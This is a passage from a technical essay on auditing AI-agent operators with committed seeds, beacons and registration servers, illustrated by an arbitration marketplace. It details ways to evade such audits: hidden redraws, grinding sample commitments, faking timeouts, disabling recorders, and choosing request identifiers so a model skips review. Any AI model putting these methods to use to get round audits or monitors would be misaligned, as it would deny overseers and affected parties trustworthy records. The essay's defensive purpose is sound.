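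If the enclave checks the hardware counter only at startup, the marketplace can start ten copies at once, have each perform run 17, and release the ruling it likes. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 proposals built on Intel's enclaves and found about 20% open to cloning, including some that use hardware counters and resist rollback.

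An auditor can also compare the tokens in the log with the computing power the operator used. This can catch schemes that leave no trace in the outputs. The marketplace that secretly favours paying sellers makes 200 extra runs in 420 disputes, so it uses about 48% more computing power than the logged runs would need. But an operator that draws a second time in 1% of disputes uses only 1% more, and ordinary variation in server load could easily hide that. An operator could also make the hidden draws on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

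A company that rents out a model can measure its use more precisely, because it handles each call. Dai and colleagues compared their own record of the traffic between harness and model with the harness's log. In one set of runs with rules fixed in advance, they found 29 of 30 omissions this way. The model provider also stored copies of all 708 calls in those runs, and every copy matched their record byte for byte. Their method assumes that the party running the recorder is honest and that the harness has no other route to the model. In the arbitration example, the operator is the suspect, so the provider's copies would be better evidence.

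None of these methods can prove that an operator with its own machines made no hidden draws. But the auditor doesn't need that proof if every dispute has a seed that the operator can't choose, because the operator can't release a ruling from any other seed. The log then only has to contain every registration, and independent servers can help enforce this.

### NoCherry

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses repeated registration in audits of private datasets. Its protocol, NoCherry, is designed for cases where someone must reveal a sample of private data, such as the questions in an AI benchmark, and would prefer to choose a flattering one.

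1. The data holder hashes each item with a secret salt (random padding) and signs the list of hashes.
2. It sends the list to several independent servers, which record when it arrived.
3. A few seconds later, a beacon run jointly by many organisations publishes a random value, which determines the sample.
4. Each server signs a receipt, and the holder reveals the selected items. Any selected item that it doesn't reveal counts as a failure.

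The servers don't communicate, so network delays could lead them to use different beacon values for the same list. To prevent this, the anchor rule requires the holder to include the number of the current beacon round, a, in the signed list, and every server to use round a + 2. Rounds are three seconds apart, and a server must reject a list unless round a + 2 is still more than one second away. If round a came at 14:03:00, the sample depends on the value from 14:03:06, and a server that receives the list at 14:03:05 or later must reject it rather than use another round.

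Karamuk and colleagues tested the rule with three local servers and the live beacon. Without it, the servers used different rounds in half the trials in which a list reached them over a span of 1.5 seconds. With it, all 807 accepted submissions used round a + 2. Some lists, however, arrive too late. When the holder set the anchor using its own clock, 126 of 140 trials succeeded at all three servers. These tests did not measure delays on a real wide-area network.

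Under the anchor rule, the holder can still register several versions of the same list, for instance with different salts, and use the one with the sample that suits them best. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad, a 10% sample misses all of them with probability 0.35. With five hidden attempts, the chance that at least one sample misses them all is 0.88. The formula is the same as for hidden draws, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is now the chance that a single sample misses every bad item. With 50 bad items, five attempts raise the chance of getting such a sample from 0.0045 to 0.022.

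Repeated attempts also make penalties less effective. With one bad item and a 10% sample, a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to deter a holder that cares only about expected profit. If the holder has five hidden attempts, the penalty has to be 99,999 times the gain.

To limit the holder to one attempt, each server registers only one list per name. The name consists of the holder's public key, a stream name and a sequence number. Whoever relies on the audit fixes the name and the required servers in advance, and demands a receipt from each server. If at least one required server is honest, at most one version of the list can collect all the receipts.

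The holder might still abandon a draw it dislikes. It can work out the sample as soon as the beacon value appears, then claim that a server didn't respond and start again under a new name. The relying party therefore asks every required server what it registered under the old name. If any server has a list signed by the holder, that list counts as the audit, and the audit fails unless the holder completes it. A new name is acceptable only if all the servers answer and none has a list under the old one, so a genuine fault at one server can make an honest holder fail.

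NoCherry can't detect items that the holder left off the list. It also has no public log of registrations, so a holder can cheat if it controls all the required servers, and it gets another attempt with each new identity it can create. The planned deployment, a video benchmark shared by several institutions, gives each institution one node by invitation.

### Registering runs instead of data

NoCherry takes a sample from data that already exist, whereas the marketplace has to commit before its agent produces anything. The marketplace would register the opening entry of a dispute, and the beacon value would go into the seed instead of being used to select a sample. Several servers would replace the single registrar in the arbitration protocol, so the buyer and the seller would no longer have to trust one organisation. The faster beacon would also shorten the wait. In tests by Karamuk and colleagues,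 receipts with clock-based anchors arrived after a median of 4.2 seconds, compared with a wait of about a minute for the NIST beacon's next usable pulse.

A marketplace would need a different naming scheme from NoCherry's, in which the holder numbers its own lists. If the marketplace numbered its own cases, it could register one dispute as case 812 and again as case 813. The name should include something both clients already know, such as the order number on the buyer's payment receipt. The buyer can then query every server for everything registered under that order. Clients also have to reject any ruling that lacks a registration receipt, because otherwise the marketplace could skip registration.

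NoCherry's remedy for an abandoned draw is harder to apply to marketplace disputes. An audit can end in failure, but if the marketplace registers a dispute and then reports a timeout, the buyer and seller still need a ruling.

### Grinding the auditor's sample

Even with a complete log, an auditor will probably replay only some of the rulings. A finished log is a dataset, so with few changes NoCherry can choose the sample. Deriving the sample from the log's own hash would be a mistake, because the marketplace could then grind the log by changing the salt in one entry and recomputing the hashes until the sample missed every edited ruling. If the auditor checked 100 of 1,000 rulings, the marketplace would need to try about three versions of the log to hide 10 edited rulings, and about 220 to hide 50.

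*Seal, Then Sample* measures this kind of attack on a protocol that checks parts of a model's computation. The protocol splits a run into chunks, commits to the values that pass between them, and then proves that a random selection of the chunks is correct. In the vulnerable version, the selection depends only on the commitments. The attacker faked one set of values in a GPT-2 run, which made 2 of the 25 chunks subject to random checks invalid. Whenever the selection included either of them, the attacker committed to new fake values and got a new selection. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop because the model didn't have to run again.

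| Chunks selected | Chance of detection per attempt | Average attempts needed to escape | Most attempts needed in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 37% | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.00 | 16 |

Even the longest search took about a fifth of a second. Adding an outside random value after the attacker has committed prevents this search by limiting the attacker to one attempt. In a control with 2,000 simulated outside values, the attacker escaped a ten-chunk check 34% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

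A beacon isn't enough if the attacker can register many sets of commitments beforehand and pick one afterwards, or choose which past beacon value to use. *Seal, Then Sample* therefore requires the registration service to accept exactly one set per request before the random value exists, and to tie every retry to the original request. The paper's software doesn't include this service, so others would have to build it.

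### What current agent records claim

Several recent designs for agent logs are presented as complete, but they mostly count actions, such as sending an email or calling a tool. A marketplace that draws ten rulings and issues one has taken a single action in this sense.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) has the strongest basis for claiming a complete record. Its system commits a record before allowing an action to run, so every action that passes through its controls has one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its record of each decision as "complete by construction". In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime issues exactly one receipt per tool call, which helps catch a model that invents results, but an operator who controls the runtime can omit receipts.

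*Mandato* (2026) goes further and claims that an auditor can verify that a log is complete "without trusting the operator", using the log, its timestamped checkpoints and public keys. By Zhao's argument, the auditor also needs evidence that no action can bypass the recorder. *Auditable Agents* (2026) is more careful, and measures the share of relevant actions a log contains separately from the amount of detail it keeps about each.

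Designs that aim for exact replay use seeds. An *EigenAI* receipt covers a request with a fixed seed, but it does not show how many other requests the operator ran. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) use fixed model weights and seeded environments so that an auditor can rerun a chain of messages between agents. They say the record's completeness can be checked cryptographically, on the explicit assumption that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. That channel would not capture a hidden draw, because the draw happens before the agent sends its message.

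*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that captures the model calls themselves, which is much closer to logging draws. By default it fails open, so the agent keeps running unrecorded if the recorder breaks. This is sensible for a debugging tool, but an operator under audit could break the recorder on purpose. An arbitration log should fail closed, so that the system cannot issue a ruling without an entry.

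### Logging a declared best-of-n service

A service that openly draws ten outputs and releases the best one discards nine per request, and its log has to show that there were no other draws. The opening entry should include the number of draws and the scoring rule, with a hash of any model that does the scoring. The operator can derive ten seeds by hashing the dispute's seed with the numbers 1 to 10, so an eleventh draw would have no valid seed. The closing entry then lists a digest and score for each draw and marks the winner. An auditor can replay all ten draws, for about 20 cents in the arbitration example, and check that the operator released the one with the highest score.

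The digests take up little space. NoCherry's commitments need about 67 bytes per item, so ten draws would take 670 bytes, and 1,000 disputes a month would take less than a megabyte. The operator also has to keep the discarded texts for as long as an audit is possible. It can't rely on regenerating them from the seeds, because a single token changed by rounding would give a different digest. At about 2 kilobytes per ruling and ten draws per dispute, the texts for 1,000 disputes would take about 20 megabytes.

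Storing the model's internal scores would take far more space. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an audit framework in which the provider commits to the scores behind each token, estimates about 1 kilobyte per token. At that rate, a dispute with ten rulings of 500 tokens each would take 5 megabytes, and 1,000 such disputes would take 5 gigabytes. The provider can delete the scores after a set period if the user hasn't asked for an audit.

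Privacy is a harder problem than storage. The log would cover private data in the case files as well as discarded rulings, which may accuse someone of fraud on poor evidence. The public log should therefore contain only salted digests. *Mandato* likewise uses hash commitments for sensitive values, so that an operator can disclose them later without keeping personal data in bulk. After the audit period, the operator can delete the texts and salts and leave the digests in the chain, which makes the discarded rulings impossible to recover or check.

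The discarded draws also show how close the case was. A buyer who lost but learns that six of the ten drafts were in their favour will probably appeal. Operators may prefer to show the drafts only to an auditor. The buyer must then rely on the auditor to confirm that the operator followed the scoring rule.

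## Withheld outputs and altered requests

Suppose the marketplace follows the whole arbitration protocol. It registers each dispute once, the beacon and the VRF fix the seed, and the log holds every registration. Only one ruling is valid, but the marketplace can still compute it, see that it favours the buyer, and withhold it by falsely reporting that its servers timed out.

How much withholding a ruling helps the seller depends on what happens when no ruling arrives. If the marketplace is allowed to register the dispute again with a new seed, the seller's chance of winning rises from 30% to 51%, the same as with one hidden draw. If the sale stands by default, the seller wins every time.

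An Ethereum proposer has a similar choice when it skips a final slot. In *Themis Consensus Extension*, Siddiqui, Nowakowski and colleagues (2026) describe a blockchain where one participant fixes a set of transactions and the next puts them in a random order that only its key can produce. They point out that the second participant can compute the only valid order and then refuse to publish it, which they consider an incentive problem that deterministic cryptography alone can't solve.

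### Cleve's theorem

A more elaborate exchange of messages between the marketplace and the buyer wouldn't solve the problem either. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties cannot toss a perfectly fair coin together if one may stop early and the other must still announce a result.

In Cleve's model, A and B exchange messages for r rounds and then each outputs a bit. When both are honest, their bits agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Cleve shows that one of them can bias the other's bit by at least ε/(4r + 1) just by choosing when to stop sending messages. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2), which is 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and 0.12 for a hundred.

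The proof uses default outputs. A party's default is the bit it would output if the other went silent at that moment.

1. Before the first message, the two defaults are independent. If both are fair coins, they agree half the time.
2. After the last message, the defaults are the final outputs, which always agree.
3. Each message changes only the receiver's default, and there are 2r messages. Agreement rises from 1/2 to 1 over these steps, so at least one message raises it by 1/(4r) or more.
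4. Suppose A sends that message and wants B to output 0. If A's own default is 0, A sends the message and then goes silent, because B's new default is more likely to match. If A's default is 1, A goes silent before sending, which leaves B with an old default that matches less often.
5. A could use the same method to push B towards 1. The biases of the two versions add up to the rise in agreement, so at least one of them is 1/(8r) or more.

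To cover defaults that aren't fair coins, Cleve adds an attacker that never sends anything. This makes 4r + 1 attackers in all, and their average bias gives the bound.

These attackers need little more computing power than an honest party. They can also be hard to notice. According to *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021), an attacker that only ever stops in one fixed round can still get half of Cleve's bias.

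More rounds reduce the bias. Cleve describes a protocol in which the parties toss many coins and take the majority, and the honest party substitutes random bits if the other stops. With 101 coins, one coin decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens 8% of the time. The bias in this protocol falls as the inverse square root of the number of rounds. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) credits Moran, Naor and Segev with a two-party protocol whose bias shrinks as fast as Cleve's bound allows.

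The theorem doesn't apply if the honest party may end without a result. *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) explains that standard cryptography can then make the bias negligible. But someone has to get the money in a parcel dispute, so a failed arbitration still needs an outcome. The theorem also doesn't apply when a majority of the parties are honest, which is why a beacon run by many organisations can produce a fair seed. The arbitration protocol has such a seed, but only the marketplace can turn it into a ruling.

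### What should happen when no ruling arrives

A simple rule is to refund the buyer if the marketplace misses a deadline. An operator that only wants its $5 commission then gains nothing by withholding a ruling for the buyer. However, an operator that favours paying sellers may also want other sellers to lose, and this rule lets it make any of them lose by reporting a timeout. If real outages affect 1% of 1,000 disputes a month, the rule also causes about three honest sellers a month to lose cases they would have won.

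A rule could instead require the marketplace to refund the buyer and pay the seller from its own funds. This also deters collusion. If the marketplace withholds a ruling in the buyer's favor to help the seller, the marketplace pays for the seller's gain, so together they are no better off. The same is true if it colludes with the buyer. But at an average price of $50, ten real outages a month would cost an honest marketplace $500, a third of the $1,500 in commission it earns from these disputes. A dishonest buyer and seller could also file a sham dispute and overload the servers so that both get paid.

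Reusing the seed takes far fewer resources. An auditor can replay a run to confirm a malformed tool call, but replaying can't confirm a power cut, so a retry after a timeout should keep the old seed. An honest operator can rerun the case when its servers recover, and a dishonest operator that fakes a timeout will get the same ruling unless rounding changes a close choice between tokens. The dishonest operator can still refuse to answer indefinitely, so the rule also needs a deadline and a default outcome.

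Fines deter withholding if they exceed what the operator gains from it. When a timeout brings a new seed, suppressing a ruling for the buyer is worth $1.50 to a marketplace with a flat commission. A $2 fine would deter it, and an honest operator with ten outages a month would pay $20. But if a seller secretly offers $100 for a win, a new seed is worth another $30, and a fine large enough to deter that would be harsh on an operator with unreliable servers. Allowing ten free misses a month wouldn't help, because a dishonest operator would use them on the ten most valuable disputes.

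Technical details can greatly affect how often honest parties miss a deadline. Karamuk and colleagues tested registration with three servers and artificial delays of up to three seconds. When the client relied on a public relay for the current beacon round, which often lagged, only 39 of 70 registrations succeeded at all three servers. Treating every incomplete registration as cheating would have misclassified 44% of these honest attempts. They suggest drawing the random value from a later round, which would give submissions more time but lengthen the wait.

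An auditor could also check which rulings the outages concealed. The marketplace would have to reveal the VRF outputs for those cases afterwards so that the auditor could replay them. Real outages don't depend on the verdict, so about 70% of them should conceal rulings for the buyer. If 20 outages all conceal rulings for the buyer, the odds of deliberate withholding rise from even to more than 1,000 to 1.

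The most complete remedy is a backup operator with the same model, case file and seed, which could issue the ruling whenever the marketplace didn't. This would also help during real outages. The marketplace would have to pay for standby machines, share private case files, and give the backup a way to compute the seed without the marketplace's VRF key.

This requires the model's weights, which a company with a closed model is unlikely to give to a registrar or a competitor. Without them, nobody else can compute the ruling. A marketplace that rents a closed model could ask the model's owner to act as the backup, but the owner would have to guarantee repeatable outputs. OpenAI, for example, doesn't guarantee them through its interface.

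### Changing the request

If the seed depends on the request, adding a single space to the case file changes its hash and gives a fresh draw. Five photographs and two statements can be arranged in 240 ways if each group stays together. With ten places for an optional extra space, there are 245,760 versions that most readers would consider the same case.

In the arbitration protocol, both sides sign one version before the beacon pulse appears, so the operator can gain only by registering the dispute again or by changing something the signed hash doesn't cover.

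The hash can easily omit the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the date, the order in which the software presents documents, and the way it resizes photographs. If the hash covers the uploaded photographs but not the resized copies the model receives, the operator can keep the seed and resize the photographs differently. Like rounding, this can change which token is selected when the choice is close, and with it the rest of the ruling, giving the operator nearly a fresh draw.

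A canonical request form is a set of rules that reduces this freedom by turning all equivalent versions of a request into the same bytes, for example by fixing field order, spacing and character encoding. For arbitration, it should produce the complete input to the model, including the system prompt and the processed images.

No such rules can recognise every equivalent request. Software can remove extra spaces, but it can't reliably tell whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. Removing spaces can also change the meaning of computer code. Karamuk and colleagues specify their format so precisely that two independent programs produce identical bytes. But a data holder can still get a new draw by reordering its items or adding a dummy one, so the protection has to come from the fixed name for each audit.

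Changing a request can also change the odds of each output. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to choose uniformly among left, right, up, down and fire. The models seemed to prefer "up", but when the prompt listed up and down first, they tended to choose "left" and "right". If an arbitration agent has a similar bias, an operator can favour one side by choosing the order of the statements, without resampling.

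### Agents that are told to choose at random

The honest agent's 30% comes from random token sampling. An operator might instead tell the agent to rule for the seller with probability 0.3. This is a poor way to implement a reference policy, because models often don't follow the probabilities in their instructions.

Gu and colleagues repeatedly asked models for one sample at a time from simple distributions. For Qwen and Gemini models, statistical tests rejected the stated distribution with p-values close to zero. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings didn't fix this. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, a Qwen3 model with its reasoning turned off produced only 42.

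They also told a model to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C about 70% of the time and server D about 0.1%. An attacker who knew this could attack server D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a guard that chose evenly. Against the two other Gemini models, an attacker could succeed 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

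Models that reason before answering may also look for a source of randomness in the request. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random and regardless of content. The models received one request at a time, each with an ordinary random identifier. In a second test, each request also included a random number between 0 and 1.

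| Model | Sent to review, out of 1,008 | Answers that followed the supplied number, out of 1,008 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 1,008 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 1,008 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1,007 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1,004 |

GPT-6 Sol came closest to the requested rate in the first test, but its choices were predictable. It seemed to treat each identifier as a number and select those in the lowest 1% of the possible range. On another 1,008 requests with new identifiers, it chose 17 of the 18 in that range and none of the other 990. When the requests were numbered sequentially instead, the models selected only multiples of 100.

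Small changes in the format of identifiers affected which requests Sol selected. Some identifiers begin with the time of their creation, so all those created in September 2026 fall about 0.64% of the way through the range. Sol selected 37 of 48 requests with these identifiers when the target was 1% and none when it was 0.5%. When Ezaki and colleagues wrote the same identifiers with hyphens, Sol selected none at either target.

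This gives whoever assigns the identifiers considerable power. The identifiers use the digits 0–9 and a–f, and any that starts with 03 or higher is outside the lowest 1%. A sender could avoid review by using only those. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that if such a sender submitted 300 requests, the chance of at least one review would be at most about 67%, compared with 95% under a true 1% audit. The 67% is based on the upper end of a confidence interval, since Sol reviewed none of the 989 relevant requests in their sample. They did not test a sender who adapts to the model, and one of the two rules they used to define safe identifiers did not hold in their later test.

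The result is worrying for arbitration because fixing the sampling seed may not help. In another experiment, agents in groups of four decided separately whether to take part in a task, with the goal of having a third of the group participate. When the agents shared an identifier, 91% of the Sol groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% expected from independent choices. Each agent ran as a separate call without a fixed seed, so this agreement shows that sampling had little influence on the decision. Even when the agents were told to choose at random and independently, 61% of the groups were unanimous. If an arbitration agent behaved this way, a marketplace that assigned case numbers could use them to choose the verdict before the beacon pulse, and every seed would still pass its checks.

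The experiments used artificial tasks with no evidence to weigh, so they don't show that case numbers influence ordinary rulings. An operator that wants a 30% lottery should still use trusted software to draw the number from the committed seed, then give it to the agent or apply it directly. Supplied numbers worked well in the tests, although only six of the 1,008 fell below the 1% threshold. Forbidding the models to use any field of the request did not work, because they then sent nothing to review.

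### Collusion and extra identities

The VRF keeps the ruling secret from the seller until the marketplace releases it. If the marketplace and seller collude, the marketplace can compute the ruling and warn the seller of a loss. The seller can then offer the buyer a partial refund to settle, or claim to have uploaded the wrong photograph and ask to refile the case. The settlement looks voluntary and the log stays complete. To prevent both tactics, the protocol would have to ban settlements and amendments between the pulse and the ruling. A short deadline for the ruling would make the ban less burdensome.

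A dishonest registrar could help the marketplace and the seller further. The protocol lets the registrar accept a case file after a deadline even if one side hasn't signed it. The registrar could wait for the pulse, let them reword the file until the seller wins, and issue a receipt with an earlier time. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can detect a false time from a single receipt, which is another reason to replace the registrar with several servers.

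Clients can also get extra draws on their own. If the parcel was a gift, the buyer and the recipient might both file a complaint. With two independent rulings, the chance that at least one favours them rises from 70% to 91%. A rule of one case per order number prevents this, but many online services have no equivalent, and anyone can open a new account. A signature can link a key to an identity, but it doesn't limit how many identities one person has. Similarly, Siddiqui and colleagues' rules keep each account's transactions in sequence but can't stop someone from opening more accounts.

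### Counting the remaining options

Let K be the number of outputs that the operator could obtain for one dispute and still release under the rules. If each has probability p of favouring the seller, the chance that at least one does is at most Kp, even if the outputs are correlated. The reasoning is the same as for the np bound.

Suppose the rules allow one new seed after a timeout, one amendment after the pulse, and one duplicate registration. Each doubles the number of options, so K is 8. The table shows what happens as the protocol removes these allowances. The last column is for a ruling that the honest agent gives once in a thousand runs, such as a permanent ban on the buyer.

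| Rules in force | K | Seller wins, if draws are independent | Kp for p = 0.3 | Kp for p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three loopholes open | 8 | 94% | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| Retries keep the old seed | 4 | 76% | 1.2 | 0.4% |
| Also one registration per order | 2 | 51% | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Also no amendments after the pulse | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.1% |

As with hidden draws, the bound is a tight limit for rare rulings but says little about close cases.

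Rounding can still add options to the last row. The bound is also valid only if p is set correctly. If the operator can choose the order of the statements, p must be the seller's chance under the most favourable order. If the agent follows case numbers that the operator assigns, p could be close to 1. The bound applies only to rulings that require a run of the model. The operator can obtain the default outcome in any dispute by staying silent.
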